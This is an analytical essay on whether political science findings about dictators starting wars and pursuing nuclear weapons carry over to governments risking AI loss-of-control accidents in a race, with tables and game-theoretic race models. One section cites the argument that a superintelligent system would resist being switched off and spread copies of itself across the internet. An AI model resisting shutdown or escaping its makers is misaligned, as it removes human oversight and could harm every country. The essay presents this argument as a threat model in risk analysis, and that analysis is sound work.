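# Deliberate war and shared AI accidents: which findings on leaders' risk-taking carry over

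## How starting a war differs from risking an AI accident

War initiation is a state's decision to be the first to threaten or use military force. One of the better-known findings in political science is that dictators whom no group of insiders can remove start more conflicts than most other leaders do. Governments also have to decide how fast to push ahead with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), even though some researchers think its makers could lose control of it, with consequences well beyond the country that built it. The leaders who start the most conflicts may not be the ones who would take the most risk with AI.

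A ruler who starts a war and a ruler who risks an AI accident both stake something very large on an uncertain outcome, but their gambles are otherwise less alike than they seem. The first might order an invasion of a neighbour, knowing that the army may lose. The second might order a national AI programme to cut its testing short to finish ahead of a foreign rival, and the resulting system may go out of control.

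### Four differences

The first difference is intent. An invading ruler means to do harm, and so does the defender, who puts all their effort into making the invasion fail. An AI programme can end in catastrophe without anyone wanting it to. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry mainly about goals whose pursuit harms people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources that people need. They borrow Stephen Hawking's image of an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant but bears the ants no malice.

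The invader can also observe the enemy. The opposing army has a size, a location and a record, and its government can issue threats. Estimates of the army's strength are often wrong, but the army plainly exists. The ruler with the AI programme can see a rival too, but the danger of an accident comes from the ruler's own programme, and the evidence for it consists mostly of engineers' test results.

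Starting a war and risking an AI accident also differ in who bears the loss. Defeat in war is a private risk, meaning the chance of a loss that falls only on the actor who takes the gamble. Real wars are messier, since both armies suffer casualties, but the defender gains what the invader loses by being beaten. The worst kind of AI catastrophe would be a shared accident risk, meaning the chance of an unintended disaster that harms the actor who causes it and its rivals alike. A country normally benefits from an enemy's blunder in war, but it would not benefit from a rival's blunder that caused such a disaster. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on competition between the United States and China, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that neither country has an interest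 in the other losing control of its AI entirely.

The last difference is that leaders can and do doubt that an AI system could escape its makers' control, whereas even a ruler who badly overrates the army's chances knows that armies can lose. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to dismiss it as science fiction. The evidence is in fact thinner than it is for war, where researchers can count past disputes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which asks how wars between smaller powers might affect AI catastrophes, treats loss of control as a future danger and finds little direct historical evidence on how conflict changes its likelihood.

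These four features do not always occur together. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, each government faced a visible enemy and understood what a nuclear exchange would mean, but the loss would have been shared. Nuclear crises are therefore useful for separating the effect of a shared loss from the effect of a danger that leaders do not believe in.

### Leaders and the people who can punish them

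A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one leader controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no group of insiders can reliably remove that leader. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Idi Amin's Uganda are standard examples. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a different kind of dictatorship, in which senior party officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and mostly kept their own posts.

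Those officials were what political scientists call a domestic audience, the voters or regime insiders who can punish a leader for a policy. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, a paper on bargaining between states, describes sanctions for failure in a crisis ranging from loss of office to death.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks uses this idea to explain war initiation in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). Weeks argues that personalist regimes have no effective domestic audience, so no one reliably restrains or removes an overly belligerent leader. Weeks also argues that these regimes tend to bring to power people who are personally inclined to use force. The first claim is about leaders' incentives in office and the second is about who gets there, so they need not both carry over to AI.

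Weeks argues that an audience restrains a leader only if it dislikes what the leader is doing, and expects civilian insiders to be more sceptical of military force than the officers who surround a junta. So even insiders with the power to punish a leader may not restrain an AI programme if they doubt that it is dangerous, or if they would rather risk an accident than lose a race.

### What losing control means, and why it could reach everyone

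Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions in a way they can no longer correct. Official definitions differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for such systems, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include a loss that people later reverse.

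According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe AI accident can happen only if a system has capabilities that let it undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access to do harm. A ruler who hurries a programme may affect all three conditions, though governments control deployment most directly.

The harm from an AI accident would not stay in the country that made the mistake, because software can spread across borders. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, since being off would defeat almost any aim it had, and that it could spread copies of itself through the internet. Its makers know the system best and have physical access to the hardware, so if they cannot stop it, a foreign government probably cannot either.

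Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. People who want a race to superintelligence usually say that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat a nuclear-armed great power. If that is true, such a system could also defeat the country that built it if nobody controlled it. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very rapid jump in capability could produce such an advantage, because with slower progress rivals would keep up or interfere. In theory, the risk of losing control is also highest during a rapid jump. They take no position on how likely that loss is, and they address people who already accept the premise about military advantage.

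In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not deliver a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test either realistically, and the defender can use decoys, randomisation and other ways of delivering a weapon. If he is right, Katzke and Futerman's argument loses its premise, and so does much of the military case for racing. An uncontrolled system could still damage other countries, though, even if it could not win a war.

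There is also a question of scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. They ended up with three grades:

- Deviation does some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
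- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

Only strict loss of control harms every country by definition. A deviation, or a bounded event in one country's power grid, might hurt the racing state and leave its rival unharmed or even ahead. The risk is then private, much like the risk of losing a battle. So the claim that an AI accident harms everyone applies to severe accidents, and a leader who pictures only small ones will not see a shared danger.

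### Accidents, misuse and wars over AI

The word "accident" is misleading because it suggests that nobody made a bad decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, start from the usual division between misuse and accidents. Misuse is people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and an accident is harm from a system behaving in unintended ways. They argue that this division covers only the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

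People at Uber chose to run a higher risk of a death that none of them wanted. Commenters on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* disagree about what to call such cases. One places negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage is more practical here because a ruler who cuts testing short raises the risk of a harm that the ruler does not want. So an AI accident is a harm that nobody intended, even if careless decisions led to it.

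*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts intentional scenarios as loss of control, including a decision to release highly autonomous systems. Someone might also instruct a system to escape oversight. An explanation of leaders' choices should group these cases with misuse, because somebody wants the outcome.

Competition over AI could also cause more or less familiar kinds of war, and Brundage distinguishes two of them from loss of control. In a flash war, automated systems on both sides react to each other so fast that serious fighting is under way before any human understands it. The name comes from the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. In a pre-emptive war, one state attacks another to stop it from acquiring an AI capability that the attacker finds intolerable. Such a war might not involve AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a state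 that escalates in a crisis solely because it fears AI has made its nuclear forces vulnerable.

The table sorts these cases by the first three differences. Belief in the danger is missing from it because that depends on the leader.

| Kind of disaster | Does a person intend the harm? | Is there a visible enemy? | Who loses? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary invasion | Yes | Yes | Chiefly the side that is beaten |
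| Pre-emptive war over AI | Yes | Yes | The target, and both sides if the war escalates |
| Flash war | Not at the outset | Yes | Both sides |
| Misuse of AI in an attack | Yes | Sometimes | The victims, who may be in many countries |
| Severe loss of control | Usually not | No | Potentially every state |

Findings about war initiation apply fairly directly to a pre-emptive war over AI, since that is war initiation. The bottom row is the hard case because a single decision to speed up a programme can raise the chance of both war and an accident. A leader's record on war could therefore matter for AI even if it is no evidence of that leader's attitude to accidents.

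### Accepting a danger and not seeing it

Suppose advisers tell two rulers that their AI programmes each have a one-in-ten chance of ending in a loss of control. One ruler believes the estimate and goes ahead because losing to the rival seems worse. The other thinks the advisers are exaggerating and also goes ahead. The first case is risk acceptance, which means going ahead while believing the danger is real. The second is risk misperception, which means going ahead because the danger is unknown, disbelieved or underestimated.

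The two orders look the same from outside, but stronger evidence might move only the ruler who disbelieves the advisers. The ruler who already believes them is choosing based on the rival and on what victory is worth. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-writers, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. That would be risk acceptance, though the loss would be shared. Dismissing superintelligence as science fiction is misperception, if the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues see a benefit in this disbelief, because a leader who does not take superintelligence seriously has less reason to attack a rival who is building it.

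Telling the two apart is harder for AI than for war. Showing that a leader underestimates a danger requires some idea of its true size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts find loss of control implausible while others consider human extinction a plausible outcome, so there is no agreed estimate to compare with a leader's belief. It is easier to establish that a leader never heard a warning, or heard it and called it nonsense. The political scientist Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, makes the related point that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do.

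### Seven candidate mechanisms

Research on war and writing on AI races together suggest seven reasons a leader might go ahead with a dangerous policy. Some involve a willingness to accept risk, others involve misperception, and a few could involve either.

1. Insulation from punishment: a leader who escapes the costs of a failed policy has less reason to avoid the failure.
2. Selection of forceful leaders: some political systems tend to bring to power people who were already inclined to use force or take large gambles.
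3. Private benefits of winning: the leader may gain more from success than the country does, and Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold unprecedented power at home as well as abroad.
4. Overconfidence: a leader may overrate the chance of success, as happens when two governments go to war and both expect to win.
5. Filtered information: subordinates who owe their jobs to the leader, or fear the leader, may hold back bad news, and Radtke, in *War is Bad Advice*, a talk on dissertation research, reports that such advisers are more common in more personalist regimes.
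6. Fear of falling behind: a leader who expects the rival to press on regardless may regard waiting as the more dangerous choice.
7. Deliberate use of shared danger as a threat: a leader may knowingly raise the chance of a disaster that would hit both sides, in order to frighten the other side into giving way.

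## Statistical studies of war initiation and nuclear programmes

Three of these mechanisms (insulation, selection and private benefits) come mostly from studies that count which governments start military disputes. Researchers can see who moved first but not what the leader believed about the danger, what punishment they expected or what they hoped to gain, so the three mechanisms are proposed explanations for a pattern. An explanation can fit wars well and still rely on something that an AI accident lacks, such as an enemy, a defeat or a liking for military force.

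### How Weeks explains the decision to fight

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks has a leader compare fighting with leaving things as they are. The comparison depends on the cost of fighting, the cost of defeat, the value of the prize and how tolerable the status quo looks. It also depends on the leader's estimate of the chance of winning. All of this fits on one line. Call the chance of winning p, the value of the prize V, the cost of defeat D, the cost of fighting C and the value of the status quo S, each as the leader personally feels it. The leader fights when

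pV − (1 − p)D − C > S

Suppose the army has a 60% chance of winning, the prize is worth 10 to the leader, fighting reduces the leader's payoff by 2 whatever the outcome, and the status quo is worth 0. If defeat would reduce the payoff by a further 20, fighting is worth 6 − 8 − 2 = −4, and the leader does not attack. If defeat would reduce it by only a further 5, with the same enemy and the same odds, fighting is worth 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, and the leader attacks.

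Weeks argues that political institutions change the numbers that go into this sum. One question is whether regime insiders can punish the leader. Another is whether the people in charge are civilians or military officers. The answers give four kinds of dictatorship:

- A machine is a civilian regime whose insiders can punish the leader, like the Soviet Union after Stalin.
- A junta is a military regime in which senior officers can do so, as in Argentina in the late 1970s.
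- A boss is a civilian leader whom nobody can reliably remove.
- A strongman is a leader of the same kind who came from the military, like Amin or Gaddafi.

Bosses and strongmen both run personalist regimes. Weeks expects them to suffer less from fighting and from defeat, and to place more value on what they could win. Weeks also expects officers to be quicker than civilians to see the status quo as threatening and to think force will work. Weeks therefore predicts that strongmen will start the most disputes, followed closely by bosses, then juntas, then machines.

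To test this, Weeks sorted regimes using answers the political scientist Barbara Geddes had collected about how individual dictatorships work. The outcome was the start of a militarized dispute, which can be a threat or a show of force as well as an attack. The unit of analysis was the "directed dyad-year", meaning one state's behaviour towards one other state in one year. Iraq's conduct towards Iran in 1980 is one observation, and Iran's conduct towards Iraq that year is another. Weeks found large differences among dictatorships. Civilian regimes with powerful elite audiences were no more belligerent overall than democracies, which is evidence against the view that the absence of elections makes a government dangerous.

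### How large the differences are, and how far neighbours explain them

Military regimes often have hostile neighbours, and Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, suspected that these neighbours explained the regimes' disputes. A long quarrel over a border leads a country to build a large army, which then has the means to seize power, and the quarrel also gives the country something to fight about. Kim first checked whether territorial quarrels precede military rule. Juntas were two to three times more likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals than in countries with no rivals of any kind. Kim found no systematic link between territorial rivalry and the emergence of other kinds of dictatorship.

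Kim then studied which states start disputes, using nearly 850,000 directed dyad-years between 1946 and 2000. The table converts Kim's estimates into odds relative to a democracy's odds of starting a dispute, which are set at 1. Disputes between any two states are rare in a given year, so the odds in the table are multiples of a small number.

| Regime | Rivalries left out | Territorial rivalries included | All rivalries included | All rivalries included, plus lasting differences between pairs of states |
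| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

With rivalries left out, juntas start clearly more disputes than machines. Once Kim includes territorial rivalries, the gap is too small to distinguish from chance, and it later changes sign. So the part of Weeks's account that rests on officers' fondness for force looks weak. (It is also the part that matters least for AI.)

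The finding for bosses holds in every column, which is the table's best evidence that personalist rule matters. A government that did not want a fight may still strike first out of fear, so Kim also ran a test that counted only states trying to change the status quo. In the versions of that test that allow for lasting differences between pairs of states, a boss's odds were roughly four times a democracy's. The dispute data also contain many minor incidents that no leader authorised, so Kim repeated the comparison with a data set of international crises, which leaves out unauthorised and accidental uses of force. The main findings held.

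Strongmen are more of a puzzle, since Weeks expected them to be the most likely to start conflicts. Their odds of doing so fall almost to a democracy's when Kim includes all rivalries, and the remaining difference is indistinguishable from chance. I would not read much into this fall, because one of Kim's two measures defines a rivalry as at least three militarized disputes over the same issues.

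A ruler who keeps attacking the same neighbour creates a rivalry, and the analysis then attributes the attacks to the rivalry. Kim acknowledges that military rulers may start rivalries on purpose. The true figure for strongmen is therefore probably higher than 1.1, though these data cannot show how much higher.

The last row also complicates Weeks's finding about machines. In the first column they are indistinguishable from democracies, as Weeks reported, but in the last column their odds are 1.5 times as high. This may be partly because Kim counted regimes that mix party rule with personal rule as machines, while Weeks would probably call some of those rulers bosses.

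### Insulation

The simplest reading of the table's first row is that a boss with no one to fear can lose a war and stay in power. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed, would apply the same reasoning to almost every dictator. In this theory, a leader stays in office with the support of a "winning coalition". Its members come from a larger group, the "selectorate", any of whom could in principle serve in a coalition. If the coalition has 100 members and the selectorate has 10,000, an insider who helps to overthrow the leader has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of a place in the next coalition. Insiders therefore stay loyal even after a disastrous war, as long as the leader keeps paying them.

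Weeks disagrees with selectorate theory about insiders' prospects. A party official who rose by seniority, or a general in an orderly army, owes the post to an organisation that will outlast the leader, and can expect to keep it under a successor. Most of the officials who removed Khrushchev kept their posts. Insiders depend on one person's favour, and expect to fall with that person, only in personalist regimes. If selectorate theory were right about insiders, machines would behave much more like bosses than they do. In Kim's estimates, a boss's odds of starting a dispute are about twice a machine's.

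Insulated leaders should also be more likely to keep power after a defeat. Argentina's junta forced out Leopoldo Galtieri within days of the surrender in the Falklands in 1982, whereas Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after losing the Gulf War of 1991. Both cases fit Weeks's account, but they are too few to show how often each kind of leader loses power after a defeat.

Another argument is that punishment makes war more likely. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans, whose work Kim summarises, found that military dictators and monarchs tend to suffer worse fates after losing power than civilian dictators do, including prison and death. A leader who expects to die on losing office will cling to it and so refuse concessions that might have kept the peace. Debs and Goemans found no significant difference among dictatorships in how strongly a war's outcome affects the leader's survival,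 which is hard to reconcile with Weeks. Kim's results also fit poorly with Debs and Goemans's theory, since monarchies were the most peaceful regimes. But Debs and Goemans were explaining involvement in war and Kim was counting who started disputes, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

The idea of insulation hardly depends on there being an enemy. Selectorate theory applies to any public failure, so a coalition that tolerates a lost war in return for private payments might also tolerate a famine. But the argument requires that the failure spare the coalition's members. A ruler can pay a general to accept defeat on a distant border, but no payment compensates the general for a disaster that kills everyone. How much this weakens the mechanism depends on the leader's share of the loss, which formal models can make exact.

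Debs and Goemans's argument is more closely tied to war because it depends on a bargain with another state. It would carry over to an AI race only where a ruler could slow down through an agreement with a rival and feared losing office over the concession.

### Selection

Personalist rulers may start more disputes because of who they are. Weeks writes that personalist regimes tend to select leaders "for personal characteristics that make them more likely to use military force". A liking for violence gives a leader no reason to cut AI testing short, so this explanation applies to AI accidents only if the same leaders also tolerate danger in general or want things that an AI programme might give them.

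Revolutions frequently end in personalist dictatorships, and those that do are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than revolutions that end in other forms of government. One explanation is that revolutions bring to power leaders who want to change the international order and tolerate a lot of risk, and personalist regimes then keep them there with nobody able to overrule them. Their tolerance of risk, unlike their wish to change the international order, may extend beyond foreign policy.

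The clearest evidence on leaders' backgrounds concerns the pursuit of nuclear weapons rather than war. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) examined which of 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 pursued nuclear weapons. Leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion against the state were 542% more likely to do so than other leaders. Countries that produce rebel leaders may also be the ones that want nuclear weapons, for instance because they are unstable or have powerful enemies. Fuhrmann and Horowitz accounted for civil war, regime type and irregular entry into office, and the result also held when they compared leaders within the same country.

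They suggest three reasons for it:

- Former rebels have fought for independence and do not like to rely on an ally's protection. Mao Zedong feared that states without the bomb would have to obey those that had it.
- People who join a rebellion and rise to lead a country tend to accept danger more readily than others.
- Former rebels underestimate the cost of a nuclear programme and overestimate their chance of completing it. They have already won against long odds, and may not see a gamble as a gamble.

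Of the last two reasons, one involves accepting risk and the other misperceiving it. Mao's record of success may have made him willing to take large risks, or it may have persuaded him that the risks were small. The statistics do not show which. None of the three reasons requires a war, though. A leader who distrusts allies might want an AI industry that depends on no other country, and a leader who has always succeeded against the odds might expect to do so again when developing AI.

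Even so, starting a nuclear programme and starting a rebellion are both ways of confronting opponents. A correlation between them is some evidence of a general appetite for risk, but it could also reflect an appetite for confrontation. Experiments can separate these explanations better than the historical record can. Kim cites work by Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam on more than 2,500 leaders, which found that those most likely to start armed conflicts had served in the military but had never seen combat. Leaders who have faced danger themselves are evidently not always more willing to impose it on others.

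### Nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a useful intermediate case between starting a war and risking an AI accident. A government that pursues nuclear weapons does so deliberately and accepts real dangers, but it need not attack anyone. Like an advanced AI programme, a nuclear programme takes years of expensive technical work, often in secret, to develop a capability that might transform the state's position.

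Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other regimes. Political scientists had long thought that regime type made little difference. Way and Weeks argued that their colleagues had missed the effect because they compared democracies with all dictatorships together.

In the draft of *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) scored each dictatorship on eight questions about the leader's personal power, such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour and whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. They then recorded whether each state was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009. Historians disagree about when some programmes began, or whether they were serious enough to count, so Way and Weeks ran their analysis twice, using two independent lists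 of dates. Libya, for example, appears as a pursuer on only one of the lists.

The estimated effect of personalist rule can depend on what else the analysis holds constant. Way and Weeks compare the problem to measuring the effect of education on earnings. Education affects what job a person gets, so holding occupation constant removes part of the effect being measured. Personalist rule similarly seems to cause military disputes, so holding a state's history of disputes constant could distort the estimate. Way and Weeks therefore measured a state's security problems by its number of neighbours, which a dictator cannot easily change. The result still held when they used rivalries and disputes instead.

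Personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons in 5.4% to 7% of their years in existence, depending on the list of nuclear programmes used, compared with 2% to 3% for other regimes. Way and Weeks then adjusted for neighbours, military resources and wealth, and left out states too small to be plausible candidates. They found that a personalist regime's odds of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year were about five to six times those of other regimes.

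Counting years of pursuit is misleading if personalist regimes are simply slow. Libya spent 33 years on a programme that produced no bomb, and each of those years adds to the personalist total. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated how likely a state that had not yet started a programme was to start one in a given year. In their basic model, the rate was about two and a half times as high for personalist regimes. This evidence is thinner because it rests on only 15 or 17 starts, and some versions of the test are not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The lower figure is probably the better guide for AI, where the relevant question is whether a leader decides to take a risk, not how long they persist with a failing project.

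### Private benefits

According to Way and Weeks, a nuclear weapon benefits the ruler of a personalist regime in ways it does not benefit the country, first by helping the regime survive. Such a ruler often has foreign enemies who would like to see a different government, and a nuclear weapon makes them more hesitant to act against him. North Korea sped up its nuclear programme after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

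A strong conventional army might also deter an invasion, but it could overthrow the ruler. Saddam feared a coup so much that he restricted communication between his senior officers, which made even basic training manoeuvres nearly impossible. A nuclear programme gives military power to scientists, who are much less likely than generals to stage a coup. Way and Weeks add that many personalist rulers are intense narcissists who treat the state's achievements as proof of their greatness.

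These studies do not measure any of these motives. Their data show who pursued nuclear weapons, while the proposed motives come from biographies, case histories and reasoning about a ruler's position. Coup-proofing is a more persuasive explanation than narcissism because it explains why a ruler would prefer nuclear weapons in particular, whereas a grandiose ruler could just as easily choose other projects, such as building palaces.

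This mechanism assumes that somebody threatens the ruler, at home or abroad, but it does not require a battlefield defeat or a taste for force. It might apply fairly well to AI, because a ruler who cannot trust an army might be drawn to automated systems that a few loyal engineers control. But the attraction depends on those systems staying under control. A stored bomb still frightens foreign governments even if the programme that built it was careless, whereas an AI system that has escaped its makers no longer protects the ruler.

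The nuclear evidence is also relevant to insulation. North Korea spent heavily on its programme in the early 1990s while large numbers of its people starved, and Way and Weeks cite an estimate that it later spent about $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2% of its estimated GDP. If there had been powerful insiders who wanted the money for something else, they might have stopped this. Foreign disapproval may even help an insulated ruler, who can blame hardship on enemies abroad.

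Way and Weeks report some evidence against that last claim in a footnote. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions are more likely to destabilise personalist dictators than party or military regimes, perhaps because personalist rulers rely on outside income to buy support. Way and Weeks reply that other regimes may adopt policies that attract sanctions only when they are unusually determined and have strong support at home, which would make them look less vulnerable to sanctions than they are. Either way, a ruler can be safe from insiders and still be vulnerable to a loss of money, so insulation has to be judged separately for each kind of threat.

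A nuclear programme differs from an AI race in who bears the risk. Sanctions mostly harm the country building the bomb, and so do the air strikes that rivals sometimes launch against its facilities, as in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. If the programme is bombed or runs out of money, neighbouring countries are safer. Studies of nuclear programmes show that personalist rulers take large risks even without starting a war, but not that they would risk destroying themselves and everyone else.

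### Why many personalist programmes fail

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, cites research finding that personalist dictators are more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Such rulers weaken the state to concentrate power in their own hands, and a weak state is bad at managing large scientific projects. Micromanaging these projects then takes a great deal of resources, and overseeing them becomes difficult.

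Braut-Hegghammer compared Iraq and Libya using documents and interviews with scientists and former officials. Saddam broke the Iraqi state into competing fragments, but its nuclear programme came dangerously close to a breakthrough before the 1991 Gulf War cease-fire interrupted it. Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions in pursuit of what Braut-Hegghammer calls a "stateless state", and Libya's programme failed badly.

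Some personalist regimes have nevertheless built nuclear weapons. North Korea eventually did, as did the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao, both of whom Way and Weeks also classify as personalist dictators. Stalin dominated a large and highly developed bureaucracy, whereas Gaddafi had hardly any. A ruler's freedom from punishment is therefore separate from the state's competence, and a forecast about AI needs to include both.

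A badly managed nuclear programme usually fails to produce a weapon. A badly managed AI programme might also produce nothing very useful, and then the ruler's willingness to take risks would matter little to other countries. But if the ruler can still buy, copy or steal enough technology to build a powerful system, the difficulty of oversight that Braut-Hegghammer describes would make an accident more likely, and other countries would share the consequences.

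## Formal models of a loss that both sides share

An insulated ruler has less reason to fear losing a war, but in an AI race somebody else's accident could hurt even a ruler who had stayed out. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how far the argument about insulation still applies. The answer depends mostly on what the rival would do if the ruler's own side held back.

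### Safety, capability and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the race model that later work keeps returning to. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

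The winner gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. A team that sees a rival succeed gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best one is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team could overtake it by setting its own level just over Δ lower. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The second team stays back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

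With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the average chance of disaster across all possible capabilities is 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities and 50% when they don't know even their own. Halving enmity lowers these figures to 42% and zero. Knowledge raises the risk here because a team that sees a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut precautions.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a payoff of zero for everyone means the disaster hurts all competitors equally. The disaster need not be extinction, since an accident that led governments to ban the technology would have the same effect on the competitors. The danger still restrains the teams somewhat, because a team that cuts its precautions increases the danger and suffers from that increase if it wins. This restraint disappears only when waiting would leave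 the danger unchanged.

### How the loss cancels

That is the case Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do. The leader pays a cost I to deploy. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gets a prize V. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. Tan allows the follower a share of the prize but expects the share to be close to nothing. If it is exactly nothing, the payoffs are:

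Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the catastrophe even though it deployed nothing. A state decides whether to lead by subtracting the second line from the first. The catastrophe term is in both lines, so it cancels and leaves πV − I. Leading is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

If I = 5, D = 100 and π = 0.6, a state prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 5/0.6, or about 8.3. This threshold would be the same if D were 1,000. With D = 100 and a prize worth 40, leading is worth 24 − 40 − 5 = −21 and following is worth −40. The state therefore deploys a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody had deployed one.

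Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 8.3 to 75, the point where deploying would be worthwhile even without a rival. A bigger catastrophe widens the region by raising the upper end without changing the lower end.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Let π now be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. A state that decides not to strike can expect to survive, because the threat of retaliation deters the other side too. Waiting is therefore worth about zero, and nothing cancels. The strike is worthwhile only if

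V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

With the same numbers the prize would have to exceed 75, and with D = 1,000 it would have to exceed 675. (Brinkmanship, in which a government raises the danger on purpose to frighten the other side, needs a different model.)

Nuclear war would also be a shared loss, so sharing the loss cannot explain why the two cases differ. They differ because restraint prevents nuclear war but not the AI catastrophe. Tan reaches the conclusion about AI by comparing a state that deploys with a state whose rival has just deployed, and does not consider the option of both states waiting.

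### A ruler who bears part of the loss

Tan's players are states that bear their whole loss. The calculation below is this report's own extension of Tan's model. It adds a ruler who may bear less of the state's loss, to account for insulation, and some chance that the rival would wait too, to test the assumption about rivals.

Let φ be the share of the loss D that the ruler personally bears. Let q, the rival's response, be the probability that the rival goes ahead if one's own side waits. Second place pays nothing, and for now both sides have the same chance of success. The ruler's two options are worth:

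Go ahead: πV − φ(1 − π)D − I

Wait: −q·φ(1 − π)D

Setting them equal gives the smallest prize for which the gamble is worth taking:

V* = [I + (1 − q)·φ·(1 − π)·D] / π

With I = 5, D = 100 and π = 0.6 as before, V* comes out as follows.

| Chance that the rival goes ahead anyway (q) | Ruler bears the whole loss (φ = 1) | Ruler bears a quarter of it (φ = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75 | 25 |
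| 0.5 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The top left figure equals Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike, and the bottom row represents Tan's AI race. If the prize is worth 40, a ruler who bears the whole loss waits in the first two rows, while the insulated ruler goes ahead in all three. In the last row, the two rulers behave identically. Insulation makes a ruler more reckless only to the extent that the rival would have matched the ruler's restraint.

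This is a large part of why the war findings do not carry over automatically. A ruler who decides not to invade a neighbour normally avoids that war, so records of who started disputes mostly describe something like the top row. An AI race could be in any row, and a personalist ruler's record of starting disputes is a guide to behaviour near the top of the table but a poor one near the bottom.

The value of φ also depends on the kind of accident. No leader is insulated from extinction, so φ cannot be as small for it as for a lost border war. But in a smaller disaster, such as an AI system wrecking the banks and the power supply, a ruler with loyal police and a private generator might get by quite comfortably. Insulation should therefore matter most when the accident is severe but survivable and the rival was willing to slow the race.

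Although an accident harms both rulers, only the one whose programme caused it takes the blame. Blame therefore does not cancel, even when the rival is certain to go ahead. Tan models something similar as a private liability, a sum that a developer must post in advance and forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system.

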